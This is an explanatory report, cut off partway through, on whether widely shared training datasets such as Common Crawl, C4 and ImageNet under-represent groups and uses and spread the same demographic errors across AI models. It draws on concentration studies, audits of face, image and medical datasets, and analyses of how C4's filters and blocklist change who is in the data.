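# Centralised training datasets as a source of demographic bias and homogenisation in AI models

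## What a centralised training dataset is and how widely it is shared

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns its task, such as photographs labelled with the objects in them, chest X-rays with diagnoses, or trillions of words of plain text. Large datasets are expensive to assemble, so developers often train on one that someone else has built. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have learned partly from a single archive of web pages that a small Californian nonprofit maintains.

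Critics worry that a few people decide what goes into a popular dataset. If they leave out part of the population, or a setting in which the models will be used, every model trained on the dataset may work badly for that group or in that setting, and someone poorly served by one model may be poorly served by the others. But sharing also makes research cheaper and easier to check, and datasets built by separate teams may have the same gaps.

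### How a model learns from examples

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, its parameters. Suppose a developer wants one that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The developer feeds in an image, the function returns a probability of pneumonia, and a formula called the loss scores how far that probability lies from the diagnosis a radiologist recorded. The training program then nudges each parameter in whichever direction would have made the loss smaller, and goes on to the next images, usually passing through the whole collection many times. The quantity it drives down is an average:

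average loss = (loss on example 1 + loss on example 2 + … + loss on example *n*) ÷ *n*

Unless the developer intervenes, every example has equal weight in that sum, so a type of patient who supplies one in a thousand images accounts for one in a thousand terms. If a type of patient supplies no images, the sum has no terms for them, and the model's accuracy on them depends on how closely they resemble patients in the dataset.

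Language models learn in the same way, but their task is to predict text. The developer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The right answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and the developer can use as much text as the computers can process. This long first stage on broad data is called pretraining. In the next stage, fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model on a much smaller dataset to adapt it to a job such as answering questions politely or summarising contracts. Fine-tuning data can come from very few people. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, mention a widely known set of judgements about which of two chatbot replies is safer, for which Peking University hired 28 annotators.

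Researchers also use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a dataset with a fixed scoring rule, often split into one part for training and another, which the model has not seen, for testing. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020) state in *Data and its (dis)contents* that if a benchmark stands in for a practical job, its data must be sufficiently representative of what the system will meet in use. This matters because the training and test data usually come from the same source. If a face-recognition benchmark has hardly any elderly faces in either part, a model can recognise elderly people very poorly and still get an excellent score.

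### Who decides what a dataset contains

Curation is the set of choices that turn raw material into a dataset: what to collect, what to keep, how to label it and how much weight to give each part. Small curation choices can have large effects. Paullada and colleagues describe how a later team rebuilt ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to develop much of modern computer vision. The team followed the original published procedure and took images from the same period, but its dataset was statistically different, mostly because of how it combined several annotators' votes into one label.

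Several parties in turn decide which web text a model is trained on. The archive mentioned above is Common Crawl, which Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded in 2007. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with its director and its main crawl engineer. Common Crawl selects pages mostly by an automatic score that favours sites many other sites link to, and it deliberately keeps hate speech and similar content because researchers might want to study it. Companies and research groups then filter the pages with automatic rules or models and publish what remains. Each model's developer chooses among these filtered collections and decides in what proportions to combine them. The people who wrote the pages seldom take part in these decisions, and many do not know that their writing is included.

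In *Q2 2026 Update*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), says the dataset should be representative of the open web in language, community and culture, and reports work on languages that large web datasets tend to overlook. However, even a perfect sample of the open web would represent only people who publish online.

### Three things that "centralised" can mean

People call a dataset centralised when one curator decides its contents (single curation), when many developers train on it (wide sharing), or when the data sit in one place (single storage). The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone.

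A network of ten hospitals training a model to read X-rays could centralise the curation of its data without centralising storage, or the reverse. In the first case, a committee might write one protocol for which scans to include and how to label them, while each hospital keeps its scans on its own servers and trains the model there in turn. If nobody outside the network uses the data, this is single curation without common storage or sharing. In the second case, each hospital might select and label scans in its own way, then copy them onto one machine to train a single in-house model. This is single storage without single curation or sharing.

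A dataset can be widely shared without being curated by one body or stored in one place. For example, fifty universities could run a web crawl together, each choosing pages by its own rules and keeping them on its own computers. If a common index let any developer train on the whole collection, a hundred models might learn from identical data.

Real datasets are less clear-cut. Common Crawl looks centralised in every sense, with one set of crawling rules, many users and one main home on Amazon's cloud service, but Baack points out that hardly anyone trains on it raw. It mainly serves as a source for other datasets. The filtered collections made from it are better examples, such as Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), where one team's rules determined the contents and many models were trained on the result. Storing copies of C4 on many machines does not change whose writing is in it.

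In this report, a centralised dataset is one whose contents are chosen by one curator or under one set of rules, and which many models use. The concern about bias arises from these two features together. Storage raises largely separate questions of privacy and security, although the location of the machines that collect the data can affect what a dataset contains. Baack reports that Common Crawl gathers extra English partly because its machines are in the United States, and multilingual sites tend to serve them the English version.

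### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case against centralised datasets runs as follows.

1. A few datasets serve many models.
2. Those datasets under-represent some groups and some uses, in that they contain less about them than a fair reference, such as their share of the people the models will serve, would require.
3. Models that learn from the datasets therefore work worse for those groups and uses.
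4. Because the models share their data, they share their failures, so the same people lose out again and again.

The second and third premises are criticisms of poor data, and could be true of a dataset that only one company uses. The fourth premise, which depends on the first, makes this an argument about centralisation. It requires the failures to be more alike than they would have been if each developer had built a dataset separately. That may not be so, since a hundred independent datasets could all omit the same villages because nobody there has an internet connection. The fourth premise also connects the argument to the wider idea of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one system or on systems with common components.

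Evidence that dataset use is concentrated does not show that this concentration causes harm. The sociologist Bernard Koch led the best-known study of how concentrated dataset use has become. In a plain-language summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled* (Koch, 2023), he stresses that the ethical risks he discusses are possible implications of low dataset diversity, not empirical findings.

### Concentration in research, 2015 to 2023

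For *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) downloaded data in June 2021 from Papers With Code, a partly volunteer-edited catalogue that linked machine-learning papers to datasets. For their main analysis, they sorted 26,691 papers into 133 communities, each working on one broad task. They then calculated each community's Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. It is 0 if papers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. A community whose five datasets had 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 uses would score 0.625.

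By 2020 the median community had a coefficient of 0.60, so the invented example is about typical. After allowing for the size and age of the communities, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Concentration grew more slowly in language research, and whether it appeared to grow at all depended on the details of the statistical model.

Researchers had alternatives, since most communities had created more datasets than they had imported, but they left many of their own unused. In the median community, 57.8 per cent of dataset-using papers relied on data made for a different task; the figure was 71.9 per cent in computer vision and 27.4 per cent in language research. Such data may represent the new task badly, as well as some groups of people, even if it suited the original task. Twelve institutions, mostly Western, had introduced the datasets behind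 more than half of the 43,140 recorded uses.

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) analysed data from the same catalogue up to mid-2022. They found that the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets accounted for as many papers as the other 90 per cent. In computer vision, the top 5 per cent accounted for as many as the rest. Part of this concentration is due to age, because older datasets have had longer to gather users. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22 per cent in language and the top 21 per cent in vision matched the rest, a distribution that is still uneven but much less so.

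Downloads are even more concentrated. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined the 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models and datasets, as of 16 March 2023. They found that 82 of them, about one in three hundred, accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. A download is a weak sign of use, though, because an automated test script can fetch the same file every night. Thousands of the least popular datasets may also be private experiments that their creators never meant others to adopt.

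In *DataFinder*, Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used an automatic method to identify which datasets papers used. They counted a dataset as used if a paper cited the article that introduced it and named it at least twice in sections such as "results" or "experiments". A manual check of 200 such matches found 92.5 per cent correct. Across 17,495 papers in language, vision, robotics and general machine learning, more than half of the papers in each field used at least one of that field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city. The strict rule missed many uses, and papers that used a top-five dataset may well have used others too, so the finding shows that a few datasets are widely shared within each field, but not that papers depend on them exclusively.

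All these studies count papers or downloads, and a paper can "use" a dataset to test a model as well as to train one. Only training bears directly on the first premise. How widely datasets are shared also varies by field. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of research on educational data, records 286 uses of 172 datasets across 204 papers, fewer than two uses per dataset on average. Small fields with local questions apparently do not converge on a few shared datasets the way large fields do.

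### Common Crawl and its descendants

For language models, the issue has moved from benchmarks to web text. Common Crawl, a web archive, now holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It does not include pages behind a login, which rules out much of social media. The best count of the models that use it comes from Baack's report for the Mozilla Foundation, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024). According to Common Crawl's summary of the report, at least 64 per cent of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) puts Common Crawl's share of the training data at over 80 per cent for both OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's first Llama.

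No count of equal quality covers 2025 and 2026, but developers have clearly continued to depend on Common Crawl. Ziems and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that most developers still include a web crawl that overlaps at least partly with it. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, an account of a November 2025 investigation by *The Atlantic*, reports that thousands of models have Common Crawl material in their training data.

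Developers in 2026 have more filtered versions of Common Crawl to choose from than they had in 2021. Until about 2023 the usual choices were C4 and Pile-CC, the latter from the research group EleutherAI. Newer ones include FineWeb, a cleaned English subset from Hugging Face; FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that an automatic scorer rated as educational; DCLM, which keeps the pages that a small classifier judged to be of high quality; and Nemotron-CC, a mixture of about 7 trillion tokens. Filtering is therefore less centralised than it was, but nearly all of the filters still start from the same crawl, and a better filter cannot recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched.

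Developers also share data without choosing to when they build on finished models. Someone who fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen model on legal documents inherits the effects of whatever data Alibaba used in pretraining. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6 per cent are listed as based on another model, while only 7.1 per cent are listed with any training dataset. Counting datasets by name therefore misses much of the sharing.

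### What is unknown about closed models and commercial use

The public knows least about the most widely used systems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, though many of the indicators had changed. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about.

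Developers can release an "open-weight" model, whose parameters are public, without disclosing its training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, and had annotators check the documentation of the 2,875 models that led the weekly rankings. Models whose makers disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads in the period up to 2022, but only 39 per cent by 2025.

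Nobody outside the companies that develop the leading commercial models can say which crawls they used, which filters they applied, or how much of the training data is licensed, synthetic or taken from users. According to Baack, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all run their own crawlers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that deals for exclusive access to data are beginning to appear. Both facts suggest that the largest firms' datasets may be becoming less similar. But private crawlers visit much the same public web, and their operators have much the same reasons to prefer Wikipedia to small local sites. Without fuller disclosure, the first premise remains neither proven nor refuted for these models.

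Studies of research papers do not show which datasets companies use to train their products. *Data Engineering for Everyone* (2021) counted how many of Facebook's publications in vision, language and machine learning used public datasets, and found 15 of 22 in 2015 and 209 of 256 in 2020. These figures cover only published research. A product team at the same company could use billions of users' photographs that outside researchers would never see, and may not use a benchmark that dominates the journals. Benchmarks do influence products indirectly, because firms look at benchmark results when they decide which methods to adopt.

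### What sharing buys

The most obvious benefit of sharing a dataset is that it saves money. Crawling billions of pages takes engineers, storage and time, and Common Crawl gives the result away. Baack credits it with enabling language-model research outside a few rich companies, and notes that some of the most open models, such as the multilingual BLOOM, came from groups that could not have collected terabytes of text themselves. Medical records and driving logs are even harder to obtain, and many researchers would have none without sharing.

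Shared data also make results comparable. If two teams train on the same examples and test their models on the same benchmark, a difference in scores is evidence about their methods. Koch and colleagues worry about concentration, but regard some of it as necessary and healthy for this reason. The need for comparability can also lead new projects to reuse the same data. BigScience, the research collaboration behind BLOOM, wanted a more multilingual dataset than the usual ones, but still included a filtered portion of Common Crawl because leaving it out could have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

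A public dataset also gives critics a single source to examine. Hagar and Bandy's *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* provides statistics on the web domains in 96 Common Crawl snapshots and the addresses of the pages in three filtered collections, so anyone can compare the data before and after filtering. Popular datasets also tend to be better documented. Among Hugging Face datasets with a written description, Yang and colleagues found that 86 of the 100 most downloaded had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. Even in the top hundred, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text.

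After critics found slurs and other offensive labels on pictures of people in ImageNet, its maintainers removed a large portion of the collection. Similar findings led to the complete withdrawal of another image set, TinyImages. However, correcting or withdrawing a dataset at the source does not change existing copies. The makers of two popular face-recognition datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, withdrew them because they contained people's faces without consent, but Koch reports that few researchers heard of the withdrawals and that papers went on using both datasets long afterwards.

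## What it means for a group or a use to be under-represented

The second premise of the case against centralised datasets is that they under-represent some groups and some uses. This claim needs a comparison. If 10 per cent of the chest X-rays in a dataset come from people over 80, that may be too few, too many or about enough, depending on what the dataset ought to match. Researchers often call data "representative" without saying what they are comparing it with, as Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*.

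### Four references

The simplest reference point is a group's share of the general population. Women are about half of the adults in most countries, so by this standard a collection of face photographs under-represents them if only a quarter show women. This standard makes sense for a model that everyone will use, but most models have a narrower group of users.

A developer building a particular product will usually care more about the people it will serve. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats the relevant population as everything a system could encounter in its field of application, and warns that nobody can show that a dataset represents a population whose make-up is unknown. Curators of centralised datasets often do not know that make-up, because they cannot foresee who will train on their data or where the models will be used. Even if they could, no single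 set of proportions would match the patients in both a children's hospital and a geriatric ward.

Curators can also give every group an equal share, whatever its size in the world. This is one way to achieve what Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard call coverage, which means including the full variety of a population without copying its proportions. One of the measures they propose is entropy:

diversity = −(*s*₁ log *s*₁ + *s*₂ log *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ log *s*ₖ)

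Here *s*₁ is the first group's share of the dataset, *s*₂ the second's, and so on. The value is highest when all the shares are equal. With logarithms to base 2, two groups split 90 to 10 score 0.47, and two equal groups score 1. Equal shares do not guarantee equal accuracy. *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021) cites a Pew Research Center study that trained several models on equal numbers of pictures of women and men. Every model still identified one sex at least somewhat better than the other.

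The remaining reference point is the number of examples needed, whatever their share of the dataset. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes data that match a population's proportions from data that let a model learn patterns which hold more generally. One per cent of a billion photographs may be plenty for learning such patterns, while 30 per cent of 200 may be far too few. The number needed depends on the task, how varied the group is and how closely it resembles the rest of the data, and nobody knows it in advance.

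The same data can under-represent a group by one of the four references but not by another. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chest X-rays, of which 2,000, or 10 per cent, come from people over 80. Suppose also that people over 80 make up 5 per cent of the country's population and 30 per cent of the patients on the wards where the model will be used. The developer sorts patients into five age bands and finds in trial runs that accuracy for the oldest band stops improving after about 1,500 images.

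| Reference | Images of over-80s required | Verdict on the actual 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the general population | 1,000 | Over-represented |
| Share of the people served | 6,000 | Under-represented |
| Equal shares for five age bands | 4,000 | Under-represented |
| Enough to learn from | 1,500 | Sufficient |

None of these verdicts is wrong. If another hospital has few patients over 80, the same dataset over-represents them there. The dataset may also be insufficient for a rarer condition. If 2 per cent of the 2,000 images show a collapsed lung, the model has only 40 examples of one in very old patients.

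When the claim is that models work worse for a group, the most direct measure of under-representation is the number of examples from that group. The group's share of the data also matters, because training minimises an average error in which a small group has little weight. Dataset makers mostly aim for coverage, meaning variety. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021, and found that 66 appealed to coverage and 15 to matching a population's proportions. Ten simply asserted that their data were representative.

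### Few examples and poor examples

A dataset can contain many examples of a group and still represent it poorly, because the examples may be stereotyped, mislabelled or all from one setting.

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) compared how many pictures each country had in large collections of web images with how varied those pictures were. They used a language model to work out which country each caption referred to, and scored how much each country's pictures of a given object varied. In the English part of Re-LAION, a collection used to train image generators, countries with more pictures tended to have more varied ones, but the average rank correlation was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Norway had more pictures than Mexico but less variety, because most of Norway's showed mountains, scenic views and bridges. Mexico's pictures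 covered more themes, but police and migrants were prominent among them, so a high variety score does not rule out stereotyping.

Labels can mislead even in a dataset designed to be diverse. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in homes at different income levels around the world. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to compare the dataset's labels with the objects pictured, and found mismatches in 38 per cent of cases, averaged across topics. Some photographs labelled "bed" show straw mats, and some labelled "refrigerator" show clay pots. A model scored against these labels will get no credit for correctly identifying a clay pot.

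Nwatu and colleagues then tested how far naming affects accuracy. They asked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find photographs from a description of an object's function, such as a place to sleep, instead of its name. The gap between the shares of correct pictures it found from richer and poorer homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points, but it found fewer correct pictures overall. Using both name and function markedly improved the results for poorer homes and slightly worsened them for richer ones. Since the model and its training data stayed the same, part of the original gap must have come from the wording of the test.

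A dataset has a different fault when all its examples of a group come from one setting. If all 2,000 X-rays of people over 80 came from intensive care, where patients lie down and have tubes in their chests, the model might do badly on an 85-year-old who walks into a clinic with a cough. Another 2,000 images from intensive care would double the number of examples but help that patient very little.

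### Missing people and missing uses

In *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues estimated where the pictures in two popular datasets, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. Of the roughly 2 million Open Images pictures they could assign to a country, more than 32 per cent came from the United States and 60 per cent from six countries in North America and Europe. About 45 per cent of their ImageNet sample came from the United States. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, supplied about 2 per cent of each sample, and China about 1 per cent.

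Shankar and colleagues also asked workers in Hyderabad to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. Models trained on either dataset were much less likely to recognise these men than the bridegrooms in the standard test images, and the ImageNet model often labelled them as chain mail. The pictures might have been unfamiliar because the men were Indian or because of their wedding clothes. In every misclassified picture the researchers checked, the face had influenced the wrong answer most, although most of the wrong answers were kinds of clothing. The test therefore does not show whether the training data had too few pictures of Indian men or too few of Indian weddings.

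*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems on Dollar Street photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. Five were commercial services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and the sixth was a model trained only on public data. Each system made five guesses per photograph, and human annotators judged whether any matched the correct label. The labels covered 117 kinds of object.

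All six object-recognition systems were less accurate in poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was also about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. All six systems identified soap in a Nepalese home as food. Some objects looked different in poorer homes, and others appeared in unfamiliar places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom.

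These systems lacked training examples of a particular use. A developer could add a million portraits of Nepalese people to the training data without teaching a model to recognise that soap, and the model might already recognise a bottle of liquid soap in a rich Nepalese household. Missing uses still harm some groups more than others, because poverty and region affect what people have at home.

DeVries and colleagues attribute the gap partly to where training pictures come from and partly to collecting them with English search terms. They did not test either explanation by retraining a model, and the companies' training data may differ from the public datasets whose geography they mapped. Some of the errors also come from Dollar Street's labels. Still, models newer than those of 2019 also show the gap. *STAMP* (2026), which proposes a way to predict how well image models handle unfamiliar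 data, reports that the models its method favours are more accurate on Dollar Street at every income level, but that the improvement is larger for richer homes.

A dataset can cover many countries and still miss many uses. Nwatu and colleagues listed the 100 objects that appeared least often in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots, and looked for them among the categories of seven image datasets. ImageNet had 8 of them and Open Images had 61. GeoDE had none because it has only 40 categories, even though its creators gathered pictures from many regions to test geographical fairness. Thirty-four of the objects were missing from all seven datasets, although some may have been there under another name.

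Centralisation may not explain these gaps, because a separately collected dataset had similar ones, at least in English captions. Basu and colleagues compared Re-LAION and DataComp, which both derive from Common Crawl, with Conceptual Captions, which Google collected with its own crawlers. Twelve of the 15 most common countries were the same in all three. Across the three, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48 per cent of the captions that named a place, African countries for 3.8 per cent and South American countries for 1.8 per cent. More than half of the English captions gave no location. In Re-LAION's Spanish captions, South America's share was 26.4 per cent.

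### Audits of health datasets

Medical data also come from a few countries. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes a review of 7,314 clinical AI studies published in 2019. The United States supplied 40.8 per cent of the datasets and China 13.7 per cent. China had about 18 per cent of the world's people and the United States has about 4 per cent, so Chinese patients were under-represented relative to population, even though critics tend to mention the two countries together.

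Within a country, people can drop out of the data at several points. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, describes these points in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). Some people never reach a clinic, and poorer hospitals may lack the money or equipment to compile a dataset. Clerks may record a patient's ethnicity as unknown or "other", and researchers sometimes delete the records of patients who do not fit a category, such as those recorded as neither male nor female. Alderman and colleagues conclude that demographic details are often recorded too poorly to show how well a dataset represents a group.

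In *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data*, Feeney, Williams and colleagues (2025) audited six public datasets of heart ultrasound scans. Only one had been released with patients' age, sex and ethnicity, and one had none of the three. Even in the best-documented dataset, a third of the patients in one group from Stanford had their ethnicity listed as "other" or left unspecified. Feeney and colleagues obtained hospital records for two more datasets. In one, TMED-2 from Boston, the patients previously listed as "other" were mostly Asian or had no recorded ethnicity.

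About 85 per cent of TMED-2's patients were white. Of its 599 labelled scans, 27 came from Black patients, and each of its three test sets contained only four or five of those. When Feeney and colleagues tested a model that detects a narrowed heart valve, its average accuracy was 73.6 per cent for white patients and 62.7 per cent for Black patients. But the margin of error for Black patients ran from 0 to 100 per cent, so the data could not show whether the model was worse for them, better or the same. TMED-2 might match the hospital's patients and still include too few Black patients to test the model on.

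### How an unbalanced test set hides a gap

A model's overall error rate is an average of its error rates for each group, weighted by the group's share of the test set, so errors on a rare group barely show:

overall error = (share of group 1 × error for group 1) + (share of group 2 × error for group 2) + …

*Gender Shades*, by Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), is the classic demonstration. In April and May 2017, they tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female, which is a different task from recognising whose face it is. Existing benchmarks had few dark-skinned women, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point medical scale, and they grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker".

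| Error rate (%) | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the new benchmark. In IJB-A, an American government benchmark of the time, they made up 4.4 per cent, and lighter-skinned men 59.4 per cent. If each group's error rate had stayed the same, including the rate for darker-skinned women, Microsoft's overall error rate on a test set with IJB-A's proportions would have been about 2.2 per cent instead of 6.3, and IBM's about 5.1 instead of 12.1.

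Portraits from the European parliaments tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African members alone, whose pictures were of consistent quality. Darker-skinned women again had the highest error rates, from 23.8 to 36.0 per cent. The study did not examine the vendors' training data, which none of the three companies described, so it shows a performance gap but not that under-representation in training caused it. Skin colour itself may not have been the reason either. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an experiment with an open-source classifier in which skin type had minimal effect.

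Official tests of face recognition still find large gaps between demographic groups. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the American standards institute NIST, reports how often programs match someone to the wrong person when searching a database of about 350,000 people. In one example, the rate of wrong matches was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so a 200-fold gap is avoidable.

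Having many members in the searched database can itself harm a group, because it gives a program more chances to pick the wrong person. NIST's database contained 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that would explain only a small part of a 200-fold difference. On its *FRTE Demographics* page, NIST names under-representation in training data as one possible cause of unequal false alarms.

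Britain's figures are similar. The National Physical Laboratory tested the program that police forces use to search a national database of photographs. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports false positives in 0.04 per cent of searches for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* notes that these rates applied at a lower accuracy setting. It also quotes the government's statement in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant bias". Both countries' figures measure errors and don't show what data the programs were trained on.

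### Groups that the labels miss

An audit can count people only by the categories in its records. NIST has no data on ethnicity, so it uses country of birth, grouped into regions. Its "West Africa" region includes Nigeria, where no ethnic group forms a majority, so a dataset could include many West African faces but no Igbo ones. Finer categories would expose such gaps, but would leave fewer people in each. The University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* mentions that some European countries avoid collecting ethnicity data for historical reasons. An auditor there may be unable to measure an ethnic group's share of either the dataset or the population.

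People also belong to several groups at once. A dataset of 500 darker-skinned men and 500 lighter-skinned women is balanced by sex and by skin type, but contains no darker-skinned women. Balancing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Two sexes, five age bands and six skin types make 60 combinations, so a dataset of 20,000 images, split evenly, would include about 333 of each. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite a project that could balance ImageNet's pictures of people on only one attribute at a time, because the combined categories had too few pictures. With enough attributes, every dataset leaves some combination out, so a critic has to say why a particular combination matters, for instance because a disease takes a different form in older women.

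Other groups have no label. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, then used a program to sort the test images into 15 clusters by their appearance and the model's predictions. The model was right about 90 per cent of the time in most clusters, but less than 60 per cent in some. Sorting the same images by recorded details, including sex, age and ethnicity, produced no group with accuracy that low, and the low-accuracy clusters did not correspond well to any of those details.

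In a similar test on pictures of skin lesions, the model's accuracy on one cluster of 738 images was only 5 per cent. The program that formed the clusters sorted images partly by the model's predictions, so it may have grouped mistakes of one kind from patients with nothing else in common. If the images share some other feature, such as a type of camera or an unusual lesion, nobody can calculate that feature's allocation until someone identifies it. The feature may not even be rare in the training data.

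## How collection and filtering change who is in the data

A group may be scarce in a training dataset because its members publish little online, or because the dataset's developers discarded much of what they found. Developers of language models discard most of the text they find. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1 per cent, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Nobody could read that much text, so developers rely on automatic filters. A filter can change a group's share of the data without referring to the group, if it happens to remove that group's pages more or less often than other people's.

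### How small differences compound

Suppose a group wrote 5 per cent of the pages in a crawl of a million. The crawl then goes through two filters in turn, each of which keeps 40 per cent of the group's pages that reach it and 60 per cent of everyone else's.

| Stage | Group's pages | Other pages | Group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5.0% |
| After the first filter | 20,000 | 570,000 | 3.4% |
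| After the second filter | 8,000 | 342,000 | 2.3% |

For any single filter, the calculation is:

new share = (old share × fraction of the group kept) ÷ (fraction of all pages kept)

Each filter multiplies the ratio of the group's pages to other pages by 40/60, or two-thirds. Five such filters would leave the group with about 0.7 per cent of the pages.

The example assumes that the second filter removes the same proportion of the surviving pages as the first removed of the original ones. If both filters test for the same thing, the first will already have removed most of what the second would catch, so the second will change little. A filter can also raise a group's share of the data if it removes a larger proportion of everyone else's pages.

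### The crawl and the language test

Common Crawl's preference for widely linked sites puts small, isolated communities at a disadvantage before any filter runs. Dodge and colleagues looked up where 175,000 pages in C4, Google's filtered version of a 2019 crawl, were hosted. The United States hosted 51.3 per cent. For every 100 pages hosted there, India hosted 3.4, the Philippines 0.1, Pakistan 0.06 and Nigeria 0.03, although all four countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A Nigerian newspaper may rent an American server, so these figures exaggerate the imbalance by an unknown amount. They also combine the effects of the crawl and the filters, because they describe the finished dataset.

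Developers then usually run a program that estimates which language a page is in. C4's makers kept a page only if the program gave at least a 99 per cent probability that it was in English. This removes people who write in other languages, as intended, but so strict a threshold may also remove bilingual pages and pages in dialects far from standard English. Dodge and colleagues measured the effect of only one of C4's filters, its blocklist, so they do not report how many such pages the language filter removed.

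Languages remain unequally represented even when a dataset is not filtered by language. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 billion pairs of web pictures and captions that a Google DeepMind team collected without filtering for language or quality. English accounted for 35 per cent of the pairs, Hindi for 0.27 per cent and Telugu for 0.04 per cent.

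### Blocklists

C4's makers also removed every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark, and every page with fewer than five sentences. These rules clear away menus and buttons, but they would also remove the posts from a forum whose members leave out punctuation.

C4's blocklist was harsher, removing any page that contained even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's compilers wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. It includes "sex" and slurs, some of which members of the insulted groups use among themselves.

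A single listed word is enough for the blocklist to remove a page, so long pages are more likely to be removed than short ones. By Dodge and colleagues' totals, the blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8 per cent), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21 per cent). The removed pages were on average about three times as long as those that stayed.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 per cent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, pages mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample they read themselves, 22 per cent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of these pages were therefore the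 kind the list was meant to remove, but the exceptions included discussions of same-sex marriage.

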